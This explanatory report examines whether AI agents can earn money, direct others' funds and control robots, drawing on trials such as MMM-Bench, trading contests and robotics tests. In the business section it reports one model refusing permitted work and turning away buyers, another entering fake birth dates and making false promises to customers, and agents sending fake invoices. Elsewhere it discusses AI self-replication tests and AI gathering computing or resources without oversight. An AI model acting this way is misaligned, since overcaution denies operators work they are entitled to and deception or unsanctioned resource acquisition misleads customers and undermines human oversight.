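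An earlier trial shows that a ready-made product does not solve the problem. In Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, the model took over a working phone app with 61 users and $350 in funds. A day later, the app had 66 users, $250.50 left and no new revenue. The model's engineering impressed the experimenters, but it spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers.

The best evidence so far comes from Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench, which appeared in December 2026. It tested three of the strongest available models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, and gave them more money. Each model devised and started five businesses, with $1,000 per business. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each also received a bank account, a debit card, card payments, web hosting, email and a browser, and could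 create further agents to help. The rules banned unsolicited messages, which the Bottleneck Labs agents had mainly relied on. They also required easy refunds, delivery within 24 hours, and a product that customers could not get by asking a chatbot.

The businesses opened on 30 November and ran for 77 hours. All 15 lost money:

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Total loss | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
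| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,013 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,282 | $256 |
| All three | 12 | $826 | $2,742 | $183 |

These losses leave out the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs has not published.

Every sale came through Google's paid advertising. Most of Claude's revenue came from reports that builders need for energy permits ($316) and from funeral programmes printed on the day of the order ($338). But the funeral business made only two sales and lost $503, more than any other business.

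The ranking was based on profit, so GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything. It spent only $65 per business on advertising. It refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, filed 21 requests for human help in a trial that allowed none, and interpreted the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away people who wanted to buy. Andon Labs says the model behaved this way because it calculated that doing nothing would be the most profitable strategy. Although that proved correct in this trial, Andon Labs added that the conclusion rested more on pessimism than on data, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet.

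Gemini showed the least restraint. It completed tasks that the other two passed to a human, twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, and promised customers things it did not yet have. Claude refused to give a false birth date.

### Judgement, customers, caution and time

GPT-6 Astra, the model just before GPT-6.2 Astra, leads both Vending-Bench 2 and CEO Arena. So either the simulations leave out something that matters in a real market, or something they reward was absent from the real trial.

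Lack of money probably did not limit these agents. The agents at Bottleneck Labs spent about $360 of their $2,100. In MMM-Bench, the worst business ended with about half of its $1,000, and Astra's businesses kept more than 90% of theirs on average. Few of these agents would have done better with a larger budget, because they had not found a profitable use for the one they had.

MMM-Bench in effect ran the first test from the previous section by changing only the model, and the number of sales ranged from 0 to 11, so judgement made a difference. But this does not show that a better model would have made a profit, since even the most successful seller spent about $156 for each sale and took in $63.

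A low conversion rate helps explain this gap. Faisal reports that about 1.7% of people who clicked on Claude's advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by humans. Eleven sales at 1.7% imply roughly 650 clicks. At 4%, the same clicks would have produced 26 sales and, at the same average price, about $1,640 in revenue. Claude's five businesses spent about $1,710 in total, so they would have nearly broken even, before paying for computing or for the work of serving the extra customers. Luck alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because with 11 sales from 650 clicks, the true rate is probably between 0.9% and 3%.

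It is harder to say why so few people bought. The agents may have shown poor judgement in their offers or web pages. But a three-day-old website has no reviews, returning customers or recognised name, whoever runs it. The typical human business behind the 4% figure has presumably been open for longer. A fair comparison would need new businesses run by people, which MMM-Bench did not include.

Trained caution accounts for much of Astra's result. A model that will not accept terms of service can hardly open the accounts an online shop needs, and neither simulation has any terms to accept. But removing the caution would not have been enough. Gemini was much less cautious and made one sale. The agents that sent fake invoices and thousands of emails were less cautious still and earned nothing. Their behaviour probably did harm beyond the lost time, because a seller that annoys strangers makes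 the people it approaches later less likely to trust it.

The trials were also very short. A new business pays for its website and advertising at once, while reviews and repeat orders come later, if at all. When Chen and colleagues cut the CEO-Bench simulation from 500 days to 50, no model they tested finished with more than its starting cash. They interpret this as weakness at coordinating decisions even towards a short-term goal. It may also mean that 50 days is too short for early spending to pay off, in which case 77 hours is far too short.

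The importance of each explanation seems to vary by case. In Project Vend's first phase, the agent had customers but lacked judgement. For Claude in MMM-Bench, the most likely explanation is that it was an unknown seller with three days to win strangers' trust, though weak offers may have contributed. Astra hardly tried. Gemini's results look more like the product of poor judgement, since it had the same opportunities as Claude and fewer inhibitions but made only one sale.

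A year-long trial could separate these explanations by including human founders who work under the same rules and with the same money. Some of the AI businesses would start with an established name and a list of past customers. If these prospered while new ones run by the same model failed, lack of reputation was the main obstacle. If human founders succeeded without a known name or past customers and the AI did not, the problem was judgement. To measure the effect of caution, a person could accept the terms of service for one group of Astra's businesses and not for another.

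Such a trial would also show whether the cost of finding a customer falls as a business becomes known. This matters because, at an average loss of $183 every 77 hours, $1,000 would last about two and a half weeks, although some of the early spending was on one-time purchases.

### When an AI could pay for itself

An AI can fund itself over some period if

R ≥ O + C

where R is revenue, O is the cost of operating the business (advertising, stock, fees and so on), and C is the cost of the computing that runs the AI. Its money must also last until the revenue arrives. A business that would be profitable in its second year still fails if it runs out of cash in the first month.

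At Bottleneck Labs, the seven agents had an R of zero. O was about $360 and C about $2,800, so together they fell about $3,160 short, or $451 per agent over the three-day trial ($150 a day). The experimenters paid the computing bill separately. If each agent had paid it from its $300, the average agent would have run out of money after about 48 hours.

The average agent would have needed ten sales to break even at $49, the lowest price on the code auditor's invoices. At a 4% purchase rate, that would have required 250 visitors, but the seven agents together attracted 11.

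Computing made up almost 90% of the cost, so cheaper models would make the target much easier to reach. If C had been ten times lower, each agent would have needed only $91, or two sales. More small businesses will be able to reach this target as models become cheaper to run, but cheaper computing doesn't help an agent that sells nothing. In MMM-Bench, the condition fails even if computing is free, because revenue covered only about 23% of the other costs.

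The condition is stricter for an AI acting alone. An operator can keep paying for a business that loses money, out of optimism or because the losses are useful research. The operator may also supply things that never appear in the business's financial records, such as the Mac computers, the accounts and the employees who deal with an angry customer. An AI acting alone would have to pay for all of these or do without. But a system that ran on somebody else's computers without permission would not have to pay C, which is one reason evaluators treat the ability to acquire computing power as a danger in its own right.

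The UK AI Security Institute tested this ability in RepliBench, a set of tasks from April 2025 covering the skills an AI would need to keep copies of itself running unaided. The best models of that time could rent computers from cloud providers, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running for long. The institute concluded that they posed no credible threat of replicating themselves. Models available in December 2026 are far more capable, so they can presumably also rent computers and may now manage the tasks that the earlier models struggled with.

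The newest evidence on earning money comes from MMM-Bench. Faisal reports that Andon Labs concluded the strongest models cannot yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close. Claude's results give this some support, since a higher conversion rate would have nearly closed the gap to profitability. Anthropic has said that if models do close it, criminals could use such agents to finance their activities, and more autonomous systems might have their own reasons to gather resources without human oversight.

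The capital bottleneck is *loosening* for an AI with an operator. AI agents already make money from vending machines in friendly offices, where people stock the shelves and approve purchases, and the best agents can sell a few things to strangers at a loss. The bottleneck is *binding* for an AI without an operator. Models given working bank accounts and $1,000 did not earn enough to cover even their advertising, and an AI without an operator would start with neither. This second rating is less certain because none of these trials tested such an AI.

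## Directing other people's money: trading, lending and payments

The agents in the business trials had to earn every dollar from customers. Fund managers control far larger sums because savers entrust money to them, and a manager with modest savings of their own may decide where to invest billions.

People can have four roles in relation to money, and a workplace pension involves all of them. The savers own the money, since they take the gains and losses. A custodian bank holds it for them, a fund manager chooses what to buy, and a broker executes the manager's orders. Only a legal person can own money, and holding or managing other people's savings usually requires a licence as well. An AI system is not a legal person and has no licence, but it can still choose investments or execute orders if a licensed firm acts on its output.

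Software has executed orders for decades. Choosing gives more power, because it settles which company gets the investment and which family gets the loan.

### How far AI chooses

Algorithms send most orders in the largest markets. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a European Central Bank research bulletin, cites a 2025 survey of the field that puts algorithmic trading based on machine learning at 60–70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets. That figure may include trading by fixed rules, since older estimates for all algorithmic trading, much of it rule-based, fall in the same range. Business Standard's *Trading with machine* describes algorithms as dominant in every segment of India's National Stock Exchange. *Algos Are 'Dominating' Buy-Side Currency Trading, Report Says* (Johnson, 2026) reports that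 their use is growing in the currency market, where $9.5 trillion changes hands each day.

These figures show who sends the orders, which is a poor guide to who picks the investments. A pension fund manager might choose a stock and instruct an execution algorithm to buy two million shares by the close. The algorithm splits the order into thousands of small purchases and chooses when and on which exchange to make each one. A market maker's program has more freedom, because it sets the prices at which its firm will buy and sell all day, within limits on how much the firm may hold.

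Language models have less freedom than either. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a June consultation report from the body that coordinates national financial authorities, found little evidence of generative AI trading fully autonomously. Firms were exploring agents that scan the news, generate trading signals and prepare orders. Some private equity managers used AI to find companies worth considering, and some large banks gave their traders assistants that compare ways to hedge a risk. A person still decides in these cases, but a manager who sees only the companies AI shortlists has in effect let it reject the others.

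Lending has gone further. The Financial Stability Board describes several banks whose models approve or decline applications for credit cards, car loans and higher credit limits, while the bank decides how much risk to accept. Most of these models are older machine-learning systems that predict who will repay.

Banks are more cautious with loans to small businesses. At one bank, generative AI drafts a preliminary credit proposal in 15 minutes instead of more than a day, but a human approver reads it. This review seems wise, because the bank reported accuracy of just "over 80%" in extracting financial data. Another bank's models flagged, at least three months ahead, more than 95% of the small-business loans that went bad in 2022. Over 80% of the flagged borrowers then avoided default, although some would presumably have recovered without the bank's help.

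Regulators want people to keep making the larger decisions. In October 2026, the Financial Stability Board told firms in its final guidance to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The board also dropped its earlier suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees", on the grounds that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

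### Language models trading real money

Outside regulated finance, several groups have let language models choose and make investments. In a contest called Alpha Arena, the research company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies from 18 October to 3 November 2025. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports that Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489, while the other four lost heavily. Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto* gives different figures for those four, but by either count the six models together lost between 28% and 30% of their $60,000.

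Fees account for part of this. Nof1 told Benzinga that in early runs the agents traded too often and took small gains that the costs erased. Gemini made 238 trades, while Claude, which lost the least of the four, made 38.

Luck could easily explain the two winners. If each model had an even chance of finishing with a profit, at least two of the six would do so 89% of the time. The models also had fixed habits. According to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini bet on falling prices more than the others, while Claude rarely did. The ranking might have been different if prices had moved differently that fortnight.

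The next contest, which ended on 3 December 2025, had a more impressive winner. Aigazine, an AI news site, reports that Grok 4.20 turned $10,000 into $14,673 in two weeks. But the models had $320,000 in total, which implies 32 accounts, and the best of 32 looks good even if none of the models has any skill. If returns had averaged zero with a standard deviation of 23%, the top account would have gained about 47% on average, which is what Grok gained. The spread in the first contest was wider, at about 34 percentage points, though the second may have involved less volatile investments.

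A much larger trial began in February 2026. Users put real money, in the cryptocurrency ether, into 3,505 vaults, and a language model traded the money in each vault for 21 days. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) explains that users owned the money but could not place trades directly. The model chose the trades, and the surrounding software rejected invalid ones and executed the rest. The models could buy 12 different tokens. Each swap cost 2.3%, so a token had to rise about 4.8% between purchase and sale to cover the fees.

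*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) combines this trial with a second one, in which about 100 agents at a time traded crypto derivatives from June to August. 43% of positions were at least 3% ahead at some point in their first 24 hours, but almost half of those closed at a loss. Closing positions automatically at preset levels would have improved the result by 0.39% per position. Some of the missed gain is visible only in hindsight, because nobody knows at the time that a price has peaked.

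Barton and colleagues also gave several leading models the same 416 recorded situations and found no statistically detectable difference in the quality of their decisions. By the earlier test, in which a better model gets the same resources, capability was not what limited these agents. A bigger budget might not have helped either, because prices over such short periods may have been largely unpredictable for any model.

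*When Agents Trade* (2025) reports more favourable results, with agents trading on live markets often beating a buy-and-hold strategy. The steadiest system, DeepFundAgent, gained 8.6% on Tesla shares and 9.5% on shares in BioMarin, a drug company. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) gave agents $10,000 each in simulated money to trade American shares and found that models able to explain finance well often traded badly.

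All these trials were too short to show skill. A trader's expected gain grows in proportion to time, while the variation due to luck grows with the square root of time. The usual measure of skill is the Sharpe ratio, the average yearly return above that of a safe investment divided by the yearly volatility. At a Sharpe ratio of S, the expected gain exceeds two standard deviations of luck only after 4/S² years. That is four years for a ratio of 1, which would be good for a professional. DeepFundAgent's ratios of 1.39 and 1.96 would have to hold for about two years and one year respectively, but its figures imply that it ran for only two or three months.

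### Why perfect forecasts would not bring unlimited wealth

Suppose an AI could forecast prices perfectly. It would still have to buy from somebody, and large orders push the price up. Traders estimate the effect with a square-root rule:

price impact ≈ daily volatility × √(order ÷ daily volume)

If a share has a daily volatility of 2%, an order for 1% of the day's volume moves its price by about 0.2%, and an order for 25% moves it by about 1%.

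Say the AI knows that a share will rise by 1% tomorrow, and that $1 billion of this share changes hands each day. If the impact is the average extra price the AI pays, its profit depends on the size of the order as follows:

| Share of daily volume | Order | Price impact | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 million | 0.20% | $80,000 |
| 11% | $111 million | 0.67% | $370,000 |
| 25% | $250 million | 1.00% | $0 |
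| 36% | $360 million | 1.20% | −$720,000 |

The most profitable order is about $111 million. At $250 million, the AI's own buying raises the price enough to cancel out the whole gain. Real profits would be lower, because selling the shares pushes the price back down.

This limits how fast a fortune can keep growing, but a perfect forecaster could still get rich. Someone with $10,000 hardly moves the price. If they earned 1% a day, they would have twelve times as much after a year and more than $100 million in under four years, and could then spread the money over other shares. The most successful real example, the Medallion fund of Renaissance Technologies, an American firm that trades by computer, has met a limit of this kind. It earned about 66% a year before fees between 1988 and 2018, but Renaissance has kept it to around $10 billion by paying out profits instead of reinvesting them all.

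Rivals also copy a trading advantage, or buy it from the same supplier. If a hundred firms run the same model on the same news, they all try to buy at once, and the price reaches the forecast level before most of their orders go through. An AI developer's best chance of a lasting advantage would be to keep its model to itself.

### Fast systems and their brakes

Automated traders can move markets without making money from it. On 6 May 2010 an American fund company's program began to sell about $4.1 billion of futures on the S&P 500 share index. It was set to sell at 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price. Fast trading programs passed the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, so the seller's program sold faster. Within minutes the Dow Jones index was almost 1,000 points below the previous day's close, but it soon recovered most of the fall.

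The order was only a few percent of a normal day's volume, so the square-root rule would predict a drop well below 1%. The rule assumes that other traders stay in the market, but many stopped trading that afternoon. Researchers still disagree about how much of the fall the program caused, and a British trader later admitted to manipulating the same futures with orders he meant to cancel. The fall in futures stopped when an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused trading for five seconds.

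A faulty software installation ruined Knight Capital, a large American broker. In late July 2012, its staff began installing new trading software on its servers but missed one of the eight. When the market opened on 1 August, an obsolete program on that server started running. While handling 212 customer orders, it sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The program executed these trades without anyone having decided to make them.

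American exchanges now pause trading in a share whose price moves too far within a few minutes, and halt the whole market when the S&P 500 falls by 7%, 13% or 20%. Brokers must run automatic checks on orders before sending them to an exchange. That rule was already in force when Knight failed, and regulators fined the firm for breaking it. Supervisors still inspect such controls. A list of AI rules kept by ICMA, a trade body for the bond markets, includes a British review of algorithmic trading controls from August 2025.

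Newer systems may need the same safeguards. Anand and colleagues simulated investors deciding whether to pull their money out of a fund. Programs that learned by trial and error all withdrew, even when the fund was sound. They had learned from each loss that staying was dangerous, and once they left they had no chance to learn otherwise. Language models stayed in sound funds but split unpredictably when the outcome depended on what other investors did. The bulletin suggests circuit breakers. These work however capable the trader is, but they would not hinder a patient AI that traded in small amounts.

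### Paying through an agent

Consumers have begun to let agents spend smaller sums. A payment system for agents needs rules for how the person sets a limit, how the agent proves that someone authorised it to pay, and who bears the loss if something goes wrong.

OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, pay through ChatGPT Wallet, which the company built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the steps. The user adds a card once, then reviews the items and total before each purchase and approves them with a fingerprint or face scan. The card network issues a token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, and charges the real card behind it. Neither the agent nor the shop sees the real number.

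The agent can therefore buy only one approved basket at a time. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026), the approval creates a record of what the user authorised. Websites can also check the agent's signed requests to tell it from an unknown bot, but a shop's fraud filter may still decline the payment.

The card's usual protections cover eligible disputes with the shop, such as over a defective item, but not a poor choice by the agent that the user approved. American law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50, but it would be hard to claim that a purchase the user approved by fingerprint was unauthorised.

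Responsibility will be less clear if people stop approving each purchase. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, proposed in 2025, offers one way to record what they delegate. The user digitally signs a mandate, such as running shoes for under $120, and the shop can check that the purchase fits it. The signed mandate proves what the user allowed, but the user may still dislike a purchase that fits it.

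An agent can also pay with stablecoins, digital tokens whose issuers promise to redeem them for ordinary currency. In x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched in 2025, a website answers an agent's request with a price. The agent signs a payment with the secret key to its wallet and repeats the request, and the website delivers once the payment is verified. The owner can cap the agent's spending at $50 by putting only that much in the wallet. The key is the only proof of permission to spend, so a thief who copies it can spend the money too. No card company can reverse a mistaken payment, and the wallet's owner normally bears the loss.

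The best public usage figures are for Meta's Muse. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up the agent in its first six weeks. A quarter of them use it daily, most commonly for shopping, and the average purchase is over $200. Meta had to ask Stripe, its payment processor, to raise credit limits in the first week. Meta did not disclose total spending. If one user in ten had made a single average purchase, the total would be about $200 million, less than 0.1% of what Americans spend online in three months.

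Those users are probably unusually trusting. *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reports that most consumers say they do not trust AI enough to let it spend their money. OpenAI tried a shopping feature called Instant Checkout in 2025 but soon moved away from it, according to *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (Inquisitr, 2026). Retailers are divided. *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI* (Albu, 2026) reports that Shopify lets Muse pay in the stores on its platform, while Amazon blocks it.

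Even when a person approves every purchase, the agent affects where the money goes by choosing what to show. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them make a sale. Osmonbekov points out that this gives Meta more influence over which sellers people find. The company that runs the agent may thus hold much of the power over these purchases.

The bottleneck on directing other people's money is *loosening* for an AI with an operator. It is largely gone for executing orders, and models already make many small credit decisions. People still make most of the large investment decisions, and the trading trials give them little reason to stop. The bottleneck is *binding* for an AI acting alone, which could hold stablecoins with only a key but would first need somebody to send it some. There is no good evidence of savers entrusting money to an AI without an operator.

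## Robots, vehicles and other machines

A shopping agent can order a washing machine, but a person or a robot still has to carry it up the stairs. People will do this for a wage. Machines can do a growing share of such work, but using them requires more than owning them.

A useful actuator needs hardware, control, power, maintenance and a place to work, and a more capable model directly supplies only the control. Boston Dynamics' robot Stretch, for example, unloads heavy boxes from shipping containers and costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000. It needs software for gripping boxes of different weights, electricity, somebody to repair it, and a warehouse with a conveyor belt in the right spot. Even then, an employee has to bring it to each container, as Rivière and Denain report in *Where Autonomy Works* (2026).

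### Machines that already take orders over a network

Some machines, such as drones, warehouse trolleys and office heating systems, already have an owner who powers them, repairs them and gives them somewhere to operate. Many also accept commands over a network, so an AI with the right account can use them the same day.

Google has let AI run the cooling in some of its data centres since 2018. Every few minutes the system reads thousands of sensors and chooses new settings, and a local controller checks the settings against safety limits before applying them. Claude has planned a rover's route on Mars (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, 2026).

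Language models have quickly become better at programming robots and other machines. In August 2025 Anthropic asked two teams of employees, none of them roboticists, to make an off-the-shelf robot dog fetch a beach ball. One team could use Claude Opus 4.1, which got stuck connecting to the robot when it worked alone. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 later did everything the teams had managed, without human help and about 20 times faster than the fastest team, but still struggled to move the ball precisely. In *Robot builds a robot’s brain*, Burke (2025) had an AI write all the code for a drone control station, then used the station with a real drone in flight.

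Finding and following a particular person indoors is harder. Andon Labs turned this job into a test called Drone-Bench, which Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* describes. The model has to write programs for five tasks:

- turn videos of an office into a map
- work out from the drone's camera where it is on the map
- fly from room to room
- recognise the person from a photograph
- follow them

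The programs run in simulation, and each passes if it does at least as well as one that Andon Labs' staff wrote with the help of coding agents.

Claude Fable 5 did best of the 15 models tested. It passed four of the five tasks in at least one of ten runs, but only three on average. On a real drone, it followed people more closely than the reference program did, but its maps were poor, and it confidently flew the drone into a wall it mistook for a doorway. The trial used slow drones in a single office, so it provides little evidence about flying through a crowd. The failure was cognitive by the test described earlier, because every model worked with the same equipment and the newer ones got further.

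The models write programs because direct steering worked badly. Andon Labs explains in its announcement of the test, *Should we be worried about how good AI is getting at coding*, that commands such as "rotate 25 degrees" made the drone too slow to follow anyone, and that models were very bad at choosing them. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* reports a slightly different problem with small open models, which navigated well but often broke the command format or failed to stop.

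*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Andon Labs test, had language models steer a robot vacuum cleaner to deliver butter in an office. A model had to find the right package, notice if the person who wanted it had moved, and wait for them to take it. It gave only simple orders such as "go forward" or "take a picture" and did not have to control the wheels itself. The best model still completed only 40% of the tasks, against an average of 95% for people operating the same robot. *LLM robots can't pass butter* adds that when the staff asked the robot to clean the office, it kept driving off the stairs. The tests used the models of October 2025, and later models would probably do better.

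An AI acting alone has no account on anybody's machines, so it would have to break in, which is possible in principle. In 2015 two security researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet while a journalist was driving it, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. But once owners notice that a machine has been hijacked, they can usually unplug it or stop charging it.

### How a model moves an arm

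Robot arms are harder to control than wheels or propellers. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass.

Most leading companies now use vision-language-action models to control robots. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces the approach to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. Google started with a language model that could interpret images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations, according to *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026). Each demonstration links camera images and an instruction, such as "pick up the banana", to the movements that carried it out.

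After training, the model receives a new image and instruction and produces numbers that specify how far to move the gripper in three directions, how far to turn it about three axes, and how far to open it. Ordinary control software then calculates the joint angles that will put the gripper there and drives the motors. The camera takes another picture and the cycle repeats.

Speed is a problem. The largest version of RT-2 ran on four AI chips outside the robot and gave only one to three commands a second. Newer models such as Physical Intelligence's π0 predict up to 50 small movements at a time, which makes the motion smoother, but the robot may continue those movements for a moment after an object has slipped.

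General-purpose language models have recently begun to control robots without a specialist model. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can specify gripper positions itself. With a $150 arm, it painted a good likeness of the Golden Gate Bridge on its fifth attempt. However, Williams reports that it pauses for seconds before each movement and is far too large to run on board a robot. When an experimenter had it control a four-legged robot's walk at 50 commands a second, the robot ran for only five seconds because the model could not keep up, according to *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), published by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网.

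Anthropic found that a model's success at operating a robot depends heavily on how the two are connected. Models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but they could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller already trained to coordinate the joints.

Precision is another weakness. 虎嗅网 reports that in 20 attempts at each task, Astra put a red block into a bowl 19 times but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot only twice. The block can land anywhere in the bowl, whereas the puzzle piece touches the edge of the slot first and the arm then has to guide it in by touch. A camera shows little of how hard the piece is pressing.

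Training data for robots are scarcer than for language models. GPT-3, the 2020 model to which Lee compares RT-2, learned from 300 billion tokens of text, most of which people had already put on the internet for other reasons. Somebody had to operate a robot for each of Google's 130,000 demonstrations, which would total about 1,100 hours if each lasted half a minute. Simulations can supply more practice, but they reproduce contact and friction less accurately than free movement.

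Physical work also demands high reliability. A robot that handles 1,000 items a day and succeeds 99% of the time fails ten times a day, and each failure may require a person to pick something up. Amazon's warehouse arm Vulcan alerts a worker in such cases. Human help is available in a staffed warehouse but would be harder to arrange in a private kitchen.

### What robots manage, and where

Rivière and Denain reviewed the evidence up to February 2026. The best results came from simple jobs in places designed around the robot:

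| Job | Setting | Success | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking items or unloading boxes | working warehouses | over 99% | near human or faster |
| Folding towels and napkins | commercial laundry clients | 99% accepted | 60% of human speed on napkins |
| Sorting parcels | one-hour uncut demonstration | about 95% | a quarter of human speed |
| Folding jeans | company tests | 75% | a tenth of human speed or less |
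| Using a key and similar feats | company tests | 52% on average | a fifth of human speed with a key |

The laundry figure is the most persuasive after the warehouse one, because a robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for ten customers over three months. But towels are all much alike, and most of the demonstrations did not show that the robot could handle a new object or an unfamiliar room, so a robot that opens the lock it practised on may fail to open a different one.

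Language models improved sharply after that review. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave models control of a simulated humanoid with three-fingered hands. Each model practised each of ten jobs five times, then attempted it in ten new rooms with only its own notes and code. GPT-6.2 Astra, the November model, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. It succeeded every time at the jobs involving a toy piano, an abacus and a conveyor. But all the models together put only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none put any laundry into the washing machine.

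There was a similar divide in October in RoboColiseum, another simulated test. General models beat specialist robot models at following instructions and judging space, but fell behind one of them on tasks such as opening doors and pouring, according to the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. It lifted the pot with both hands once the experimenters told it to hold the handles, so the failure was at least partly cognitive. When the experimenters stopped telling a model how far each movement had missed, its success rate fell from 90% to 80% and the average attempt lengthened from 33 minutes to 58.

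On real robots, the leading language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks in a test called RoboDojo-RC. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in model fees, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). Playground also finds rapid progress on five tests that it has followed since January 2025. The share of tasks that the best system could do reliably, meaning in at least four out of five attempts, rose from 17% in August 2025 to 25% a year later and 43% by November 2026.

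Playground projects that if this pace continues for another year, the top system would finish about nine in ten of the hardest tasks, at about three minutes and $12 each. These savings would come entirely from failing less often. The system now succeeds once in ten attempts, at $115 per success, so each attempt already costs about $11.50 and takes three minutes. A person paid $20 an hour who did the same job in a minute would cost 33 cents, so model fees would also have to fall about 35-fold to match that cost.

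Forecasts about robots have a poor record. Bhamidipaty and colleagues quote a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every household in the country would have one by 2020. Bhamidipaty and colleagues still think the evidence now points to robots arriving. Playground's measurements support that view at least on control, but three months is a short period for projecting a year ahead.

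Bhamidipaty and colleagues also found that good behaviour in text may not carry over to a robot. Claude models were nearly always helpful and safe in written scenarios, but they often misread their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The scenarios were meant to provoke failures, so these rates do not apply to ordinary use, but a robot that sometimes makes such mistakes needs supervision.

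### Counting the machines

Most of the world's robots use little AI. The International Federation of Robotics counted 4.66 million industrial robots in operation at the end of 2024. Factories installed 542,000 that year, more than half of them in China. The large majority follow fixed scripts. A welding arm in a car plant, for example, makes the same joint thousands of times and stops if the car isn't where it should be.

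There are far fewer humanoid robots. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 in 2025, while IDC, another research firm, put the figure at about 18,000. Many went to laboratories, exhibitions and centres that collect training data. A video of a humanoid doing housework does not prove that it works autonomously. Rivière and Denain note that when 1X's $20,000 robot Neo appeared to water plants, it did not seem to be acting on its own. A remotely controlled robot is useful to its operator, but it does not show that an AI could do the job.

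Driverless taxis are the clearest case of autonomous machines working among the public. In early 2026 the American company Waymo had about 3,000 cars and provided more than 400,000 paid rides a week, or around 19 per car per day. Baidu's Apollo Go, its largest Chinese rival, reported a peak of more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025. Some other services still kept an employee in the car, so fleet sizes are hard to compare.

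Waymo's cars drive themselves but can request advice from remote staff. The company said in February 2026 that it had about 70 such staff on duty at any time, or one for every 43 cars. This is enough on a normal day. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, however, many cars requested confirmation at dead traffic lights at once. The requests piled up and cars stopped in the road. More remote staff would have helped, or cars that needed confirmation less often at dead traffic lights.

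Price also limits the number of robots. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can do three-quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of all job tasks. If prices keep falling as they have in the past, that share will double about every eight years and take 40 years to reach 10%. Mass production could change this considerably, but cheaper control alone would not, because buyers would still pay for motors, gears and repairs.

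### How long 100 million would take

Suppose there are 50,000 capable robots and the world needs 100 million to do a large part of its physical work. The number has to grow 2,000-fold. Since 2 multiplied by itself 11 times is 2,048, this takes about 11 doublings:

doublings = log₂(target ÷ starting number)

At one doubling a year this takes 11 years, and at one every six months it takes 5.5. Real counts give a range of answers:

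| Starting point | Machines | Doublings | Years at one a year | Years at two a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round figure | 50,000 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 5.5 |
| Humanoids shipped in 2025 (IDC) | 18,000 | 12.4 | 12.4 | 6.2 |
| Waymo cars, early 2026 | 3,000 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 7.5 |
| Industrial robots, end of 2024 | 4.66 million | 4.4 | 4.4 | 2.2 |

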